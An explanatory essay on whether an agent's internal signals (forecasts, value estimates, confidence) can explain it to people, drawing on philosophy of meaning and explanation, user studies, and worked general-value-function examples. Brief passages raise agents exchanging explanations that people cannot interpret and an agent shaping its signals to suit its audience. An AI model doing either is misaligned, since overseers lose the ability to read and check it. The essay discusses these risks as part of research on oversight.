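# Can an AI agent's internal signals explain it to people when they are not in human terms?

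## The claim and the background it needs

An artificial intelligence (AI) system's internal signals are quantities it computes for its own use, such as forecasts of what a sensor will soon read, estimates of how well things will turn out, and measures of how reliable those estimates are. These signals shape what the system does, but the people who work with it usually see only its behaviour. Researchers in explainable AI, the field that tries to make such systems understandable, disagree about how much people gain from seeing the signals, because the signals are often not in human terms, meaning words, symbols or concepts that people already share.

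*Exploring the Impact of Machine-Learned Predictions on Feedback from an Artificial Limb* (Parker, Edwards and Pilarski, 2019) provides a small, clear example. Five people, blindfolded and with music in their earphones, each used a thumb joystick to swing a robot arm back and forth between two walls. The arm's software had learned to predict the electrical load on the arm's motor over roughly the next 0.6 seconds. When the prediction passed a threshold, shortly before the arm hit a wall, a small motor on the person's shoulder buzzed.

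The software behind the buzz computed a number, a forecast of strain on a motor, which Parker and colleagues suggest one might think of as the device's "pain". A person might take the buzz to mean "there is a wall" or "stop pushing", but the software computed neither of these. People cannot sense motor load, and the buzz is not a natural sensation, so interpreting it takes training. The participants had some help. In a practice run, the same buzzer had gone off whenever the arm pressed hard against a wall, and most people already take a vibrating phone as a prompt to do something.

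It is harder to say whether the buzz explains anything. It warns of a collision, but there is no machine decision behind the arm's path for it to explain, because the person steers with the joystick and the software only predicts. Someone who knows how the software works can also explain why the buzzer went off, but that doesn't explain the arm's path.

### The 2022 claim

The arm study is part of the evidence for a broader claim about agents, which are systems that sense their surroundings and choose actions in pursuit of a goal. *Prediction, Knowledge, and Explainability* (Kearney, Günther and Pilarski, 2022) states that teams of people and agents are "more effective when an agent's internal estimates are made public to collaborators", even though these signals are "not necessarily in human terms or symbols". It also calls sharing these estimates "a viable form of communication and explanation".

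Those phrases contain two claims that need different evidence. The first is that people do the task better when they can perceive the agent's estimates. The second is that perceiving the estimates helps people understand the agent. Better results don't establish understanding, since a parking sensor helps even a driver who has no idea how it works. The article is a perspective piece with no new experiment, and the studies it cites mostly concern results. Pilarski co-wrote the three most directly relevant studies.

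Kearney and colleagues distinguish two forms of explanation. In introspective explanation, an agent analyses and evaluates its own signals and decisions. For example, an agent might forecast collisions and track how much the forecast varies. If it relies less on a forecast that varies a lot, they count this as the agent explaining its decision to itself. In exteroceptive (or public) explanation, an agent conveys its internal signals to other agents or to people. They put introspection first because an agent has to commit to a decision before it can justify it to others.

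The word "explain" may not fit the introspective case. An agent that weights its forecasts by their reliability is using information sensibly, much as a navigator does when trusting the newer of two charts. But no one has asked a question and no one understands an answer, so it is doubtful that this counts as explanation. Public explanation doesn't raise this doubt, because it involves a person who either comes to understand something or does not.

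Kearney and colleagues say they leave the signals outside human terms because of how such an agent learns. An agent that runs for long enough will meet circumstances its maker did not foresee, and if it can describe the world only in categories its maker supplied, it cannot describe the new ones. Forecasts avoid this limit because the agent can learn them without labelled examples. It predicts a sensor reading, waits, compares the prediction with what arrives and corrects itself. It needs no "human ontology", a ready-made list of the kinds of thing there are, and it can add new forecasts and matching self-assessments as it goes along. In a 2023 doctoral thesis, *Letting the Agent Take the Wheel*, Kearney went further and argued that an agent should choose its predictions for their usefulness in decisions, not for accuracy alone. Predictions chosen that way need not match anything a person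 would think to name.

This argument explains well why an agent can work without a human vocabulary. It doesn't show whether people can understand the agent without one, and only experiments with people can settle that.

How far a signal is from human terms also matters. Motor load is an engineering quantity with a name and a scale, and Parker and colleagues chose the threshold at which the buzzer came on. Kearney and colleagues similarly argue that anyone who knows which signal a forecast adds up, over what period and under what behaviour, knows what the forecast is about, even if that specification doesn't explain it intuitively in ordinary language. The numbers inside large networks are furthest from human terms because nobody chose or defined them, so success with a robot arm is weak evidence about them.

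### Agents, rewards and networks

A robot vacuum cleaner is an agent. Its observation is everything it can perceive at a given moment, in the form of numbers: the bumper switch, the wheel speeds, the battery level and perhaps a camera image. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on an observation. "If the bumper is pressed, back up and turn" would be a very short policy, while others are calculations too long to state in a sentence. The reward is a single number that the agent receives at each step and that defines what it should seek. For instance, the vacuum might get a point for every gram of dust it collects and a heavy penalty for letting its battery run out in the middle of the room.

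Reward is what the agent receives now, while a value estimate is its learned forecast of how much reward will follow from a situation or an action. A bare hallway yields no dust and therefore no reward, but it can have a high value because it leads to a kitchen full of crumbs.

Many agents act by comparing value estimates, so these estimates are obvious candidates for an explanation. Suppose a cleaning robot turns left because its estimate is 4.1 for left and 2.7 for right. That is the reason as far as the calculation goes, but a person who reads the two numbers learns only which option scored higher and by how much, not whether the crumbs, the battery or a chair leg made the difference.

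The robot arm's forecast has the same structure as a value estimate, but it predicts motor load instead of reward. Researchers call this kind of forecast a general value function, whatever signal it predicts.

An agent that faces few situations can keep its estimates in a table, with one entry per situation. For larger problems, engineers commonly use a neural network, which is made of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its incoming numbers by adjustable weights, adds up the products and passes on a result. Training repeatedly changes the weights in small steps until the network's outputs are good enough. When a network takes in the pixel values of a cat photograph and outputs the label "cat", each layer in between turns one list of numbers into another. The list that a layer computes for a given input is its activation.

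Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, contrast large trained networks with SHRDLU, a program that Terry Winograd developed at MIT in 1968. SHRDLU moved virtual blocks in response to English instructions. Its rules were all explicit, including one that prevented two blocks from being in the same place at the same time, so anyone could read the rule to find out why it had refused an instruction. A large trained network has no such rules to inspect, and its patterns of activation have no simple symbolic interpretation.

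### Symbols and what ties them to the world

A symbol, in the strict sense, is an arbitrary token that a system handles by explicit rules based only on the token's shape. The word "horse" does not look like a horse, and a program can sort, copy and combine the word without any contact with horses. Harnad's *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990) adds that symbols must combine in a regular way, so that someone can interpret the whole system, not just one piece. A thermostat contains no symbols by this standard, because it behaves as if it followed the rule "furnace on below 70 degrees" but does not contain that rule.

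Most internal signals are like the thermostat in that a person can describe what they do, but the words are the person's own. The buzz on the shoulder is at least an arbitrary token, but there is only one, so it cannot combine with others into a message such as "wall on the left, nearer than last time".

Grounding is whatever connects a signal to the thing it stands for. Harnad illustrates the problem of grounding with a person trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-only dictionary, where every definition leads to more unknown characters. This would be very difficult for someone learning Chinese as a second language, though people who decipher ancient scripts do something similar by drawing on their first language and their knowledge of the world. It looks impossible for someone with no language at all. Coelho Mollo and Millière extend the problem from symbols to the lists of numbers in neural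 networks. They also warn that researchers use "grounding" for five different things and often confuse them. They consider referential grounding, the connection between an internal state and what it refers to in the world, to be the central one.

When a machine sends a signal to a person, the signal must be connected to what it stands for in both the machine and the person. In the robot arm the connection is causal, since readings from the motor train the prediction and the prediction switches the buzzer. Harnad would not yet call that meaning. A camera image has the same kind of causal connection to the object in front of the lens, but it stands for something only when someone interprets it. Here the participant is the interpreter. Roughly like the second-language learner, the participant already knows about walls and collisions and has one new token to match to them.

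That matching is easier when the signal's meaning stays the same. *Learning to Partner* (Parker, 2024) describes later work in which devices keep adapting their feedback while a person uses them, and suggests that this could draw people into closer engagement with a prosthesis. It may, but it could also leave the person learning a signal whose meaning changes as they learn it.

### Three questions and three answers

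Whether internal signals can explain an agent to people comes down to three separate questions:

- Does the signal mean something definite, so that it goes reliably with some state of the world or of the agent?
- Can people learn to read it, in the time and with the attention that they have?
- Does reading it explain what the agent does?

The answer to one of these questions can be yes while the answer to another is no. Anyone who has a copy of a neural network can inspect every exact number in its calculation, but Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, observe that researchers do not regard this as enough to understand the network. They also discuss the "sentiment neuron", a single activation that OpenAI reported in 2017, which tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative in tone. Anyone can read that label, but Hewitt and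 colleagues suspect that it misleads, because whatever the network is responding to probably differs from human sentiment in systematic ways that no one has yet worked out. In the robot arm case, there was a definite signal that people could use after a five-minute practice run, but there was no machine decision behind the arm's movement for it to explain.

Proposals for dealing with such signals fall into three broad groups. Kearney and colleagues would show people the signals as they are and let them learn through shared experience what the signals go with. Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues (2021), in *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm*, would have the system translate its internal signals, whatever form they take, into symbols its users already understand, because raw signals alone put too heavy a load on users. Hewitt and colleagues would teach people new concepts,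 and coin words for them, wherever the existing vocabulary has no match for what the machine computes.

The positions are closer than they may sound. Kambhampati and colleagues want a symbolic channel in addition to pictures, demonstrations and the like, and they grant that a system with more than human skill may have to teach its users new concepts. Hewitt and colleagues concede that a long description in ordinary words may be possible for any machine concept, but they object that people could not do much with a paragraph where they need a word. Much of the disagreement is over whether users should interpret the raw signals or engineers should translate them first. Translation risks losing whatever the shared vocabulary cannot express.

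Untranslated signals cause a further problem when all the partners are machines. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) raises the possibility that agents working together will exchange explanations that no person can interpret. It recommends making these explanations understandable so that people can oversee the group or join it partway through.

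*Concept frustration* (2026) still describes aligning human-interpretable reasoning with machine representations as "a central challenge" for explainable AI. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026) reports a test in which people worked alongside an agent that explained itself from its own learned policy. The results may mean that explanations do more to help people adapt to an agent than to improve their immediate performance on the task. If so, a short experiment could miss the benefit that Kearney and colleagues have in mind, and measuring only the score at the end of a session would be a poor test of their claim.

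## What makes a signal an explanation, and how to test it

A fair test of the 2022 claim has to measure more than task scores. It also has to apply two standards, because a signal can convey a lot without explaining anything. The first is what a signal needs in order to convey something, which philosophers of language have worked out. The second is what people want from an explanation, which philosophers of science and psychologists have worked out.

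### What a signal conveys

Grice (1957) distinguished two senses in which one thing can mean another. Red spots on a child mean measles, which is an example of what he called natural meaning. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Communication* describes natural meaning as involving some kind of causal relation. Words have non-natural meaning, as do three rings on the bell of a bus, which mean that the bus is full only because conductors use them that way.

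Unlike the spots, the rings can mean something that isn't true. If the child turns out not to have measles, the spots never meant measles. But if the conductor made a mistake and the bus wasn't full, the three rings still meant that it was.

In Grice's account of non-natural meaning, a person means something by an act if they intend it to produce a belief in an audience, and intend this to happen because the audience recognises that intention. He gives the example of showing a husband either a photograph or a drawing of his wife with another man. The photograph would make the husband suspicious even if he found it by accident, but the drawing would do so only if he realised that someone was trying to inform him and not just doodling.

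Making an agent's internal signals public is more like showing the photograph, because a person can learn from a forecast or a confidence value without recognising anyone's intention. This is useful to someone who doubts the agent's honesty, since the agent did not choose to state the signal. People can misread the signal and the channel can fail, but the signal is not a lie, at least as long as training doesn't reward the agent for shaping it to suit its audience.

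Instruments that people build are harder to classify. A car's fuel warning lamp is a natural sign in that it lights up because the tank is nearly empty. But if the lamp comes on when the tank is full, the driver will say that it means low fuel and is wrong, which is how people talk about the bus bell. Grice noticed the same difficulty with traffic lights. A red light means that traffic is to stop, yet it sounds odd to say that anyone in particular meant this when the light changed. *Natural Meaning for Natural Language* uses instruments that display information in conventional symbols to argue that the line between natural signs and language is at least blurred.

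That argument draws on the philosopher Fred Dretske, whose *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981) strictly defined what information a signal carries. A signal carries the information that a fact F holds if the probability of F is 1 given the signal and the receiver's background knowledge K, but less than 1 given K alone. In symbols, P(F | signal, K) = 1 and P(F | K) < 1.

As long as the wiring works, a buzz from the robot arm makes it certain that the forecast of motor load has passed its threshold, but not that the arm is about to hit a wall, because forecasts can be wrong. By Dretske's definition, the buzz therefore carries information about the forecast and none about the wall. Under a looser standard, by which a signal only has to change the probabilities, it carries some information about both. Under either standard, a claim that a signal means something definite should specify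 whether it concerns the inside of the agent or the world outside, because the person operating the joystick wants to know about the wall, while anyone who wants the agent explained needs to know what is happening inside it.

David Lewis's *Convention* (1969) explains how an arbitrary signal gets its meaning. In one of his examples, Paul Revere waited for lanterns in a Boston church tower, one if the British were coming by land and two if by sea. The man in the tower had a rule for which signal to send in each situation, and Revere had a rule for what to do when he saw each signal. The lanterns had meaning because the two rules matched, and swapping the signals would have worked just as well if both men had done it. In Pavlovian signalling, a device uses a fixed rule to turn a learned prediction into a token that it sends to a person. An engineer sets the device's rule, and the person has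 to learn a matching one.

Lewis also pointed out that in the simplest systems a signal can be read as a report or as a command, and nothing determines which reading is right. This applies to the buzz, because participants would move their thumb the same way whether they took it to mean "there is a wall" or "stop pushing". Flawless responses therefore do not reveal which meaning a participant has in mind, or whether they have either.

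### What an explanation adds

In the Delft University of Technology thesis *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, Verhagen (2026) separates transparency (disclosing information about an agent) from explainability (clarifying that information). By this distinction, showing a value estimate on a screen is transparency. We need a more exact account of what would also make it clarification.

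James Woodward argued in *Making Things Happen* (2003) that an explanation lets people work out what would have happened if things had been different, and that causes support such answers. On his account, one quantity causes another if an intervention on the first would change the second. An intervention is a change that can affect the second quantity only through the first. A falling barometer goes with an approaching storm, but moving the needle by hand does not change the weather, so the reading does not explain the storm. Similarly, an agent's forecast might rise and fall with its behaviour only because both depend on the same sensor, in which case the forecast would not explain the behaviour.

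Any action has far more causes than people want in an explanation. Tim Miller's 2019 review of the social sciences for AI researchers found that people select a few of these causes by comparison. Someone who asks "why did it do that?" usually means "why did it do that rather than this other thing?" Keenan and Sokol (2023), in *Mind the Gap!*, call the preference for such contrastive explanations the most prominent finding that AI researchers have taken from social science. This finding led many of them to counterfactuals, which are statements of how the outcome would have differed if part of the situation had been different.

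The relevant cause depends on what the action is compared with. If someone asks why the cleaning robot turned left rather than right, the answer may be that there were crumbs on the left, but if they ask why it didn't return to its charger instead, the answer may be that its battery was full. The robot's value estimates alone don't answer either question.

Montese (2026), in *Explaining Agent Intentions*, gives the example of a self-driving car that is changing lanes when another vehicle cuts in. The car brakes to a halt, though it could have slowed down gently, or kept its speed and expected the other driver to yield. Explaining the stop means identifying what caused the car to stop rather than do one of these other things. Montese adds that an explanation is part of a conversation, so it also has to be brief, relevant and understandable to the person who asked.

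That last condition makes an explanation depend on who receives it. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, give the example of a doctor who explains a diagnosis differently to a patient than to colleagues. They conclude that explaining requires a shared vocabulary, which Kearney and colleagues dispute. Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024), in *Intention-aware policy graphs*, observe that making an explanation correct, which depends on the sender, tends to conflict with making it usable, which depends on the receiver. A full breakdown of a model's code would be the most reliable explanation, but the easiest one to follow might be a misleading simplification.

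### Four tests and a fuel lamp

Between them, these accounts sharpen the three questions about internal signals into four tests, because the question of whether a signal explains what the agent does divides into influence and prediction:

- Tracking: the signal varies with a definite quantity inside the agent.
- Influence: that quantity helped to produce the action.
- Decoding: a person can learn what the signal indicates.
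- Prediction: the person can then predict what the agent will do in new cases, or can answer questions of the form "why this rather than that?"

An engineer can check tracking and influence without users, because both are facts about the machine, but testing decoding and prediction requires people. The fuel lamp shows how a signal can pass some of these tests and fail others.

A float in the tank produces an electrical reading, and the lamp lights when the reading drops below a threshold. An engineer can test tracking by sweeping the reading through its whole range and recording when the lamp comes on, and a working lamp passes this test.

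To test whether a signal influences behavior, the engineer changes only the reading. She feeds a false "nearly empty" reading to a car with a full tank. The lamp lights, but an ordinary car drives exactly as it did before because its driving doesn't depend on that reading, so the lamp fails the test. Draining the tank would stop the engine, but it wouldn't isolate the reading's influence because it changes the fuel as well.

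With a neural network, the equivalent experiment is to overwrite part of an activation while keeping the input the same, and see whether the action changes. If it doesn't, the overwritten part may still normally affect the action, because another part of the network may be doing the same job. If the action does change, the engineer may have inserted a value that never occurs in normal operation, in which case the effect may be weak evidence about ordinary behaviour.

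A decoding task measures whether people can read the signal. The experimenter gives participants time to learn it, then presents it without other clues and asks them what the internal quantity is. Drivers would do well with the lamp, which the manual explains in a line, but they could learn from it only whether the tank is below the threshold. A decoding task should therefore measure how precisely people can read a signal as well as whether they beat chance.

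A driver who sees the low-fuel lamp can predict that the engine will soon stop. This prediction is about petrol, not about anything the car decides. The lamp doesn't explain why the car took the ring road rather than the road through town, because the driver chose the route.

Now suppose that a driverless taxi has the same lamp and heads for a filling station whenever the reading drops below the same threshold. The false reading sends the taxi to the filling station, so the quantity does influence the action. A passenger who knows what the lamp indicates can predict the detour and explain why the taxi turned off instead of continuing to the airport. Whether a signal explains anything depends on what the agent does with the quantity behind it, and nobody can discover that by studying the display.

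Good predictions are not enough either. Suppose the taxi ignores the float and decides when to detour from a separate estimate of its remaining range, based on recent fuel use. On most days the lamp and the detour would still go together, and passengers would still predict correctly. But the lamp would not be faithful, because it would not show what caused the detour. Passengers would find this out on a steep mountain road, where higher fuel use would make the taxi detour while the lamp was dark.

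Some research methods deliberately build this kind of outside explanation. The policy graphs of Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues require no access to an agent's workings. An observer records how often the agent takes action *a* in situation *s*, and how often situation *s′* follows. The observer multiplies the two frequencies, P(*a* | *s*) × P(*s′* | *s*, *a*), to get the probability of each step. The observer then proposes a desire, such as delivering soup, and adds up the probabilities of all paths from the present situation that end with the desire fulfilled. The total is the agent's "intention" at that moment.

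An explanation based on these totals might be that a car stopped because it had a high intention to avoid collisions. This could predict the car's behaviour very well even if nothing inside the car corresponds to that intention. Another weakness, which Montese identifies, is that the total combines how strongly the agent favours an outcome with how easy the outcome is to reach. She proposes comparing the total with the highest value the agent could attain if it chose every action to fulfil that desire. The corresponding safeguard for explanations from internal signals is the influence test.

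### Measuring what people can do

Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that the field had no standard metric or experimental protocol for testing new methods, so researchers relied on intuition or improvised. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* collects measures for evaluating explanations of agents that learn from reward. It urges researchers to measure what people can do with an explanation, because ratings only show what people think of it.

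In next-action prediction, the simplest of these measures, participants see a situation and an explanation and choose what the agent will do next. This is easy to run, but agents often take hundreds or thousands of actions to reach a goal, so someone could predict the next action without knowing the goal. In goal prediction, participants instead pick the agent's goal from a list. For counterfactual questions, they say what would have to change in the situation for the agent to act differently, or make the change themselves in an interactive program. The paper also recommends a comparison group that gets no explanation, since people can sometimes guess well without one.

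In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) tested explanations by asking people to predict an agent's goal. They trained agents to play the arcade game Ms. Pacman with four different rewards, so that one ate dots, one hunted ghosts, one tried to survive and one tried to lose a life as fast as possible. One hundred people then saw moments from the game with an explanation and chose the agent's goal from the four. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

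| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during its training | 53.0% |
| Chart and description of the reward the agent expects at each of the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Sentence describing the agent's next action | 28.7% |
| Image highlighting what most influenced the next action | 22.5% |

Towers and colleagues conclude that only the video helped people do better than guessing across the goals. The video shows behaviour, not an internal signal, so its success does little to support Kearney and colleagues' claim. The chart of expected rewards is much closer to what they have in mind. People identified the life-losing agent from the chart in 50.5% of cases but were near chance on the other three goals. Only the life-losing agent expected negative rewards, so participants could recognise it by the minus sign, but they could make little of the forecast's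 size or its pattern over time.

The results for the highlighted images were more worrying, because the most common answer was wrong for all four goals. Towers and colleagues suggest that people and the network disagree about which parts of the screen matter for a given goal. If so, participants interpreted the images consistently, but using human assumptions that did not match the network's. The whole survey took a median of 14 minutes. Longer practice might have corrected the misreading, but practice without feedback might equally have reinforced it.

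A study with counterfactual questions had a better outcome. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) used an agent with a world model, which learns to predict how the situation will change after an action. They added a second model that runs the prediction backwards. Given the action a person wanted and the result it should have had, this reverse model generates a picture of the situation the agent would have needed to be in to choose that action.

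Seventy people watched this agent fail to make coffee in a simulated kitchen, in four scenarios where someone had tampered with the surroundings. The recipes used odd ingredients such as lava so that people could not work out the answer from common sense. A control group of 33 saw a video and four snapshots. The other 37 saw the same material, but each snapshot came with the picture of what the agent needed. Everyone then chose one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being correct. Singh and colleagues report that the pictures significantly improved people's understanding of the agent's policy.

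This is good evidence that people can use an agent's expectations to find out why it failed, once a model has turned those expectations into an image. It is less clear how far this generalises, because the researchers deliberately trained the agent so narrowly that any change to the kitchen could make it fail, and showing the picture beside each snapshot made the task similar to spotting the difference between two images. *Objective Metrics* warns more generally that counterfactual explanations commonly contain the answer to the counterfactual question. The reverse model was also added for the explanation. To check influence directly, a researcher would build the kitchen in the picture, put the agent in it and see whether it makes the coffee.

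### Why scores, satisfaction and trust mislead

Researchers often rely on measures that are easier to collect, such as how well a person and a machine perform together, or whether people say they trust and understand the machine. All of these can improve without people understanding the machine any better.

A team's score can rise just because people defer to a machine that is better at the task than they are. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found this pattern throughout a set of earlier studies that had credited explanations with better results. In one study, people identified fake hotel reviews with 51.1% accuracy alone and 74.6% with an AI system's help, while the system alone scored 87.0%. People could have scored higher by accepting all of the system's answers, without understanding them.

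For their own experiments, Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good, so that people would gain nothing by blindly agreeing with the AI. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative, or to answer questions from a law school admission test. After screening, each version of each task had around 100 participants. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence as a percentage, and some saw both of these and an explanation. The explanations were highlighted phrases for the reviews and short written arguments for the test questions.

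On the beer reviews, people alone got 82% right and the AI got 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence figure got 89%. Adding highlights for the recommended answer gave 88%, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.24), and explanations made no significant difference on the other two tasks either. Although average accuracy did not change significantly, explaining the recommended answer on the beer reviews and the law questions made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. People relied on the AI more in both cases. On the book reviews, explanations improved accuracy by 5% over the confidence figure when the AI was wrong, perhaps because its mistakes there were easy to spot.

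One of the researchers, not the AI, wrote the explanations for the law questions, using a test preparation book to help write an argument for each possible answer. These explanations could not have been faithful to the model's reasoning, but they still made people more likely to accept its wrong answers. Participants also liked some explanations more than their results warranted. On the beer reviews, 70% found the AI's help useful when it came with the best human-chosen highlights, compared with 57% when they saw only the confidence figure.

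The confidence figure is itself an internal signal. Together with the recommendation, it improved accuracy as much as the highlights and arguments did. This supports the first half of the 2022 claim, that people do better when they can see an agent's estimates, although the design cannot separate the effect of the number from that of the recommendation.

Trust is even easier to produce than agreement. In an experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, a researcher asked to go ahead of people at a library copier. When the request was small, 60% said yes if they heard no reason, 94% if the researcher claimed to be in a rush, and 93% if the researcher gave the empty reason "because I have to make copies".

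In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) looked for the same effect with software. Thirty people with IT backgrounds used an app to plan a diet for an imaginary mother who disliked salad. Ten saw no explanations. Ten saw placebo explanations, such as a statement that the app needed the mother's details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". The last ten saw explanations with actual content, such as a statement that the app used the details to work out calorie needs, and also saw how certain the system was.

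Median agreement with "I trust the algorithm and its recommendations", on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3 with no explanation, 4 with the placebo and 5 with the real explanation. The medians for feeling that one had understood how the app processed the data were 3, 4 and 4. The placebo also affected choices. Four people in the placebo group and four in the real-explanation group picked the salad the app recommended for lunch, and nobody in the group without explanations did.

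Each group had ten people, so Eiband and colleagues describe these results without testing them statistically. The app was a mock-up with no algorithm behind it, so even the real explanations described a calculation that never took place, yet people felt they understood it. Eiband and colleagues recommend that later studies compare an explanation with a placebo as well as with no explanation, so that researchers can tell whether any benefit comes from the explanation's content.

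Empty explanations do not always increase trust. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues had people judge whether Eurovision songs were winners or losers with help from an AI. Participants given bogus explanations, which were plausible but had little connection to the system's reasoning, were less inclined to follow the AI and leaned towards their own intuition. Whether empty explanations raise or lower trust therefore varies with the setting, which is another reason not to treat trust as a measure of understanding.

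Signals that are not in human terms may instead lower trust. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) showed people an image classifier whose explanations made either more or less sense to humans. When the explanations made less sense, people significantly underestimated the classifier's accuracy, regardless of the accuracy they had observed. An agent that displays raw internal signals might lose trust that its performance deserves, so a low trust rating would not show that its signals are uninformative.

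In the Ms. Pacman study, Towers and colleagues asked participants how well they had understood each kind of explanation and how easy it had been to identify the goal. Neither rating correlated with the number of correct answers for any of the four kinds. When the explanation was a sentence about the next action, participants who were more confident in an answer were less likely to be right.

Bansal and colleagues caution that tasks such as guessing a model's output can mislead researchers about which explanations will help a team make good decisions. Researchers should use prediction tests to find out whether people understand an agent, but to find out whether people work well with it, they should measure how well they do the actual task together.

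### Can coordination be a kind of understanding?

A defender of Kearney and colleagues could object that this is the wrong standard. Understanding comes in degrees, and much of it is never expressed as answers to questions. A rider can understand a horse, and a sailor a boat, without being able to explain what either will do. Philosophers call this knowing how, as opposed to knowing that. If someone works smoothly with an agent after hours of feeling its forecasts on their skin, it seems arbitrary to deny that they understand it.

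Understanding does come in degrees. Keenan and Sokol also hold that a user's understanding of an automated system is not simply yes or no, and that communication can succeed without perfect understanding. The four tests do not need a single pass mark. People can decode a signal in more or less detail, and they can predict an agent in a narrow or a wide range of situations. The passenger in the driverless taxi, for example, understands only one of its decisions.

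There is also some evidence that people learn about an agent by working with it. Verhagen found early indications that how much people and agents depend on each other affects how people adjust their trust, and suggests that acting jointly helps people match their trust to how trustworthy the agent is. People can't learn this way from a short survey with still images, like the one about Ms. Pacman.

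Smooth coordination alone is still ambiguous, for the same reason Lewis's neutral signals are. A person who has learned to stop pushing at every buzz may understand what the device predicts, or may only have learned a habit that works in one room at one threshold. To tell which, an experimenter could move the walls, change the threshold or give the agent a different goal, and see whether the person adapts sooner than someone who practised without the signal.

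None of this requires participants to put anything into words. If the agent did A, an experimenter can give a participant control of the simulation and ask them to set up a situation in which it will do B, instead of asking them why it chose A over B. Someone who can do this reliably, in situations they have not practised, knows what affects the agent's choice. It would be hard to deny that they understand that choice, even if they have no name for the signal they learned from.

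## What an agent's predictions and self-assessments say

Someone who sees an agent's forecast on a screen, or feels it as a buzz, still needs to know what it is about. For a general value function, three parameters are meant to specify this. Kearney and colleagues also describe signals an agent can use to assess its own forecasts. How much a person can learn from any of these depends on how the agent computes them.

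### Three parameters and a cold wind

A general value function forecasts the future total of some signal, and gives the near future more weight than the distant future. Three parameters define it:

- Cumulant: the signal to add up, such as the load on a motor.
- Policy: the behaviour that the forecast assumes, such as "keep moving the arm to the right".
- Discount: a number from 0 to 1, written γ, that sets how quickly later readings lose weight.

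The total itself is the return:

Gₜ = Cₜ₊₁ + γCₜ₊₂ + γ²Cₜ₊₃ + …

Here Cₜ₊₁ is the cumulant one step from now, Cₜ₊₂ the cumulant two steps from now, and so on. The general value function is the average return from a situation *s* if the agent follows the policy, written V(*s*) = E[Gₜ | Sₜ = *s*]. When the cumulant is reward, this is an ordinary value estimate. With a discount of 0.9, the forecast covers roughly the next ten steps.

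*Pavlovian Signalling with General Value Functions in Agent-Agent Temporal Decision Making* (Butcher, Brenneis and colleagues, 2022) provides a case simple enough to work out by hand. In a simulated forest clearing called the Frost Hollow, a player gathers heat in a sunbeam but loses all of it if they are in the open when a cold wind blows. In the simplest version, the wind blows for 2 steps in every 10. An agent forecasts the wind with a discount of 0.9 and a cumulant that is 1 when the wind blows and 0 when it doesn't.

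When the wind is 4 steps away, the next three readings will be 0 and the two after that will be 1. Those two contribute 0.9³ + 0.9⁴ = 1.385. The wind returns every 10 steps, so each gust counts 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.349 times as much as the one before. The total over all future gusts is 1.385 / (1 − 0.349) = 2.13.

Butcher and colleagues also used a countdown forecast. Its cumulant is 1 on every step, and its discount is 1 until the wind starts and 0 at that point. The sum therefore gains 1 for each step and stops when the wind arrives, which makes it the number of steps remaining. A perfectly trained agent would compute these values:

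| Moment | Rising forecast | Countdown forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 5 steps before the wind | 1.91 | 5 |
| 4 steps before | 2.13 | 4 |
| 3 steps before | 2.36 | 3 |
| 2 steps before | 2.63 | 2 |
| 1 step before | 2.92 | 1 |
| First step of wind | 2.13 | 1 |
| Second step of wind | 1.26 | 9 |

The countdown is close to human terms, because people can convert steps into seconds. The rising forecast is harder to read because it isn't a probability, a time or a number of gusts. Its value is also ambiguous, since 2.13 occurs both 4 steps before the wind and on its first step. Someone who knows all three parameters but sees only "2.13" can't tell whether the wind is coming or has already started. They would have to remember whether the previous value was 1.91 or 2.92.

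The countdown does not show how strong the wind will be. If the cumulant measured the wind's strength, a wind twice as strong would double the rising forecast but leave the countdown unchanged. Both forecasts are also averages. If the next wind is equally likely to be 2 or 10 steps away, the ideal countdown is 6, even though the wind will not come in 6 steps.

### How the agent learns a forecast

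An agent can't wait for an endless sum before it corrects a forecast. Temporal-difference learning gets around this by using the agent's own next forecast as a stand-in for everything that comes later. Each update has four steps:

1. The agent turns what it observes into a list of numbers called features, x₁, x₂ and so on, and computes its forecast V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … from learned weights.
2. One time step passes. The agent reads the cumulant C and computes a forecast V′ for the new situation.
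3. It computes the temporal-difference error, δ = C + γV′ − V. This is the gap between its earlier forecast and a slightly better informed one.
4. It corrects each weight by wᵢ ← wᵢ + αδxᵢ, where the step size α sets how large the corrections are.

Suppose the agent in the Frost Hollow has one weight for each moment of the cycle. It has already learned the value 2.36 for 3 steps before the wind, but its forecast for 4 steps before is only 1.50. No wind blows between these two moments, so C = 0 and δ = 0.9 × 2.36 − 1.50 = 0.62. With a step size of 0.1, the forecast rises from 1.50 to 1.56. After many repetitions, it reaches 2.13.

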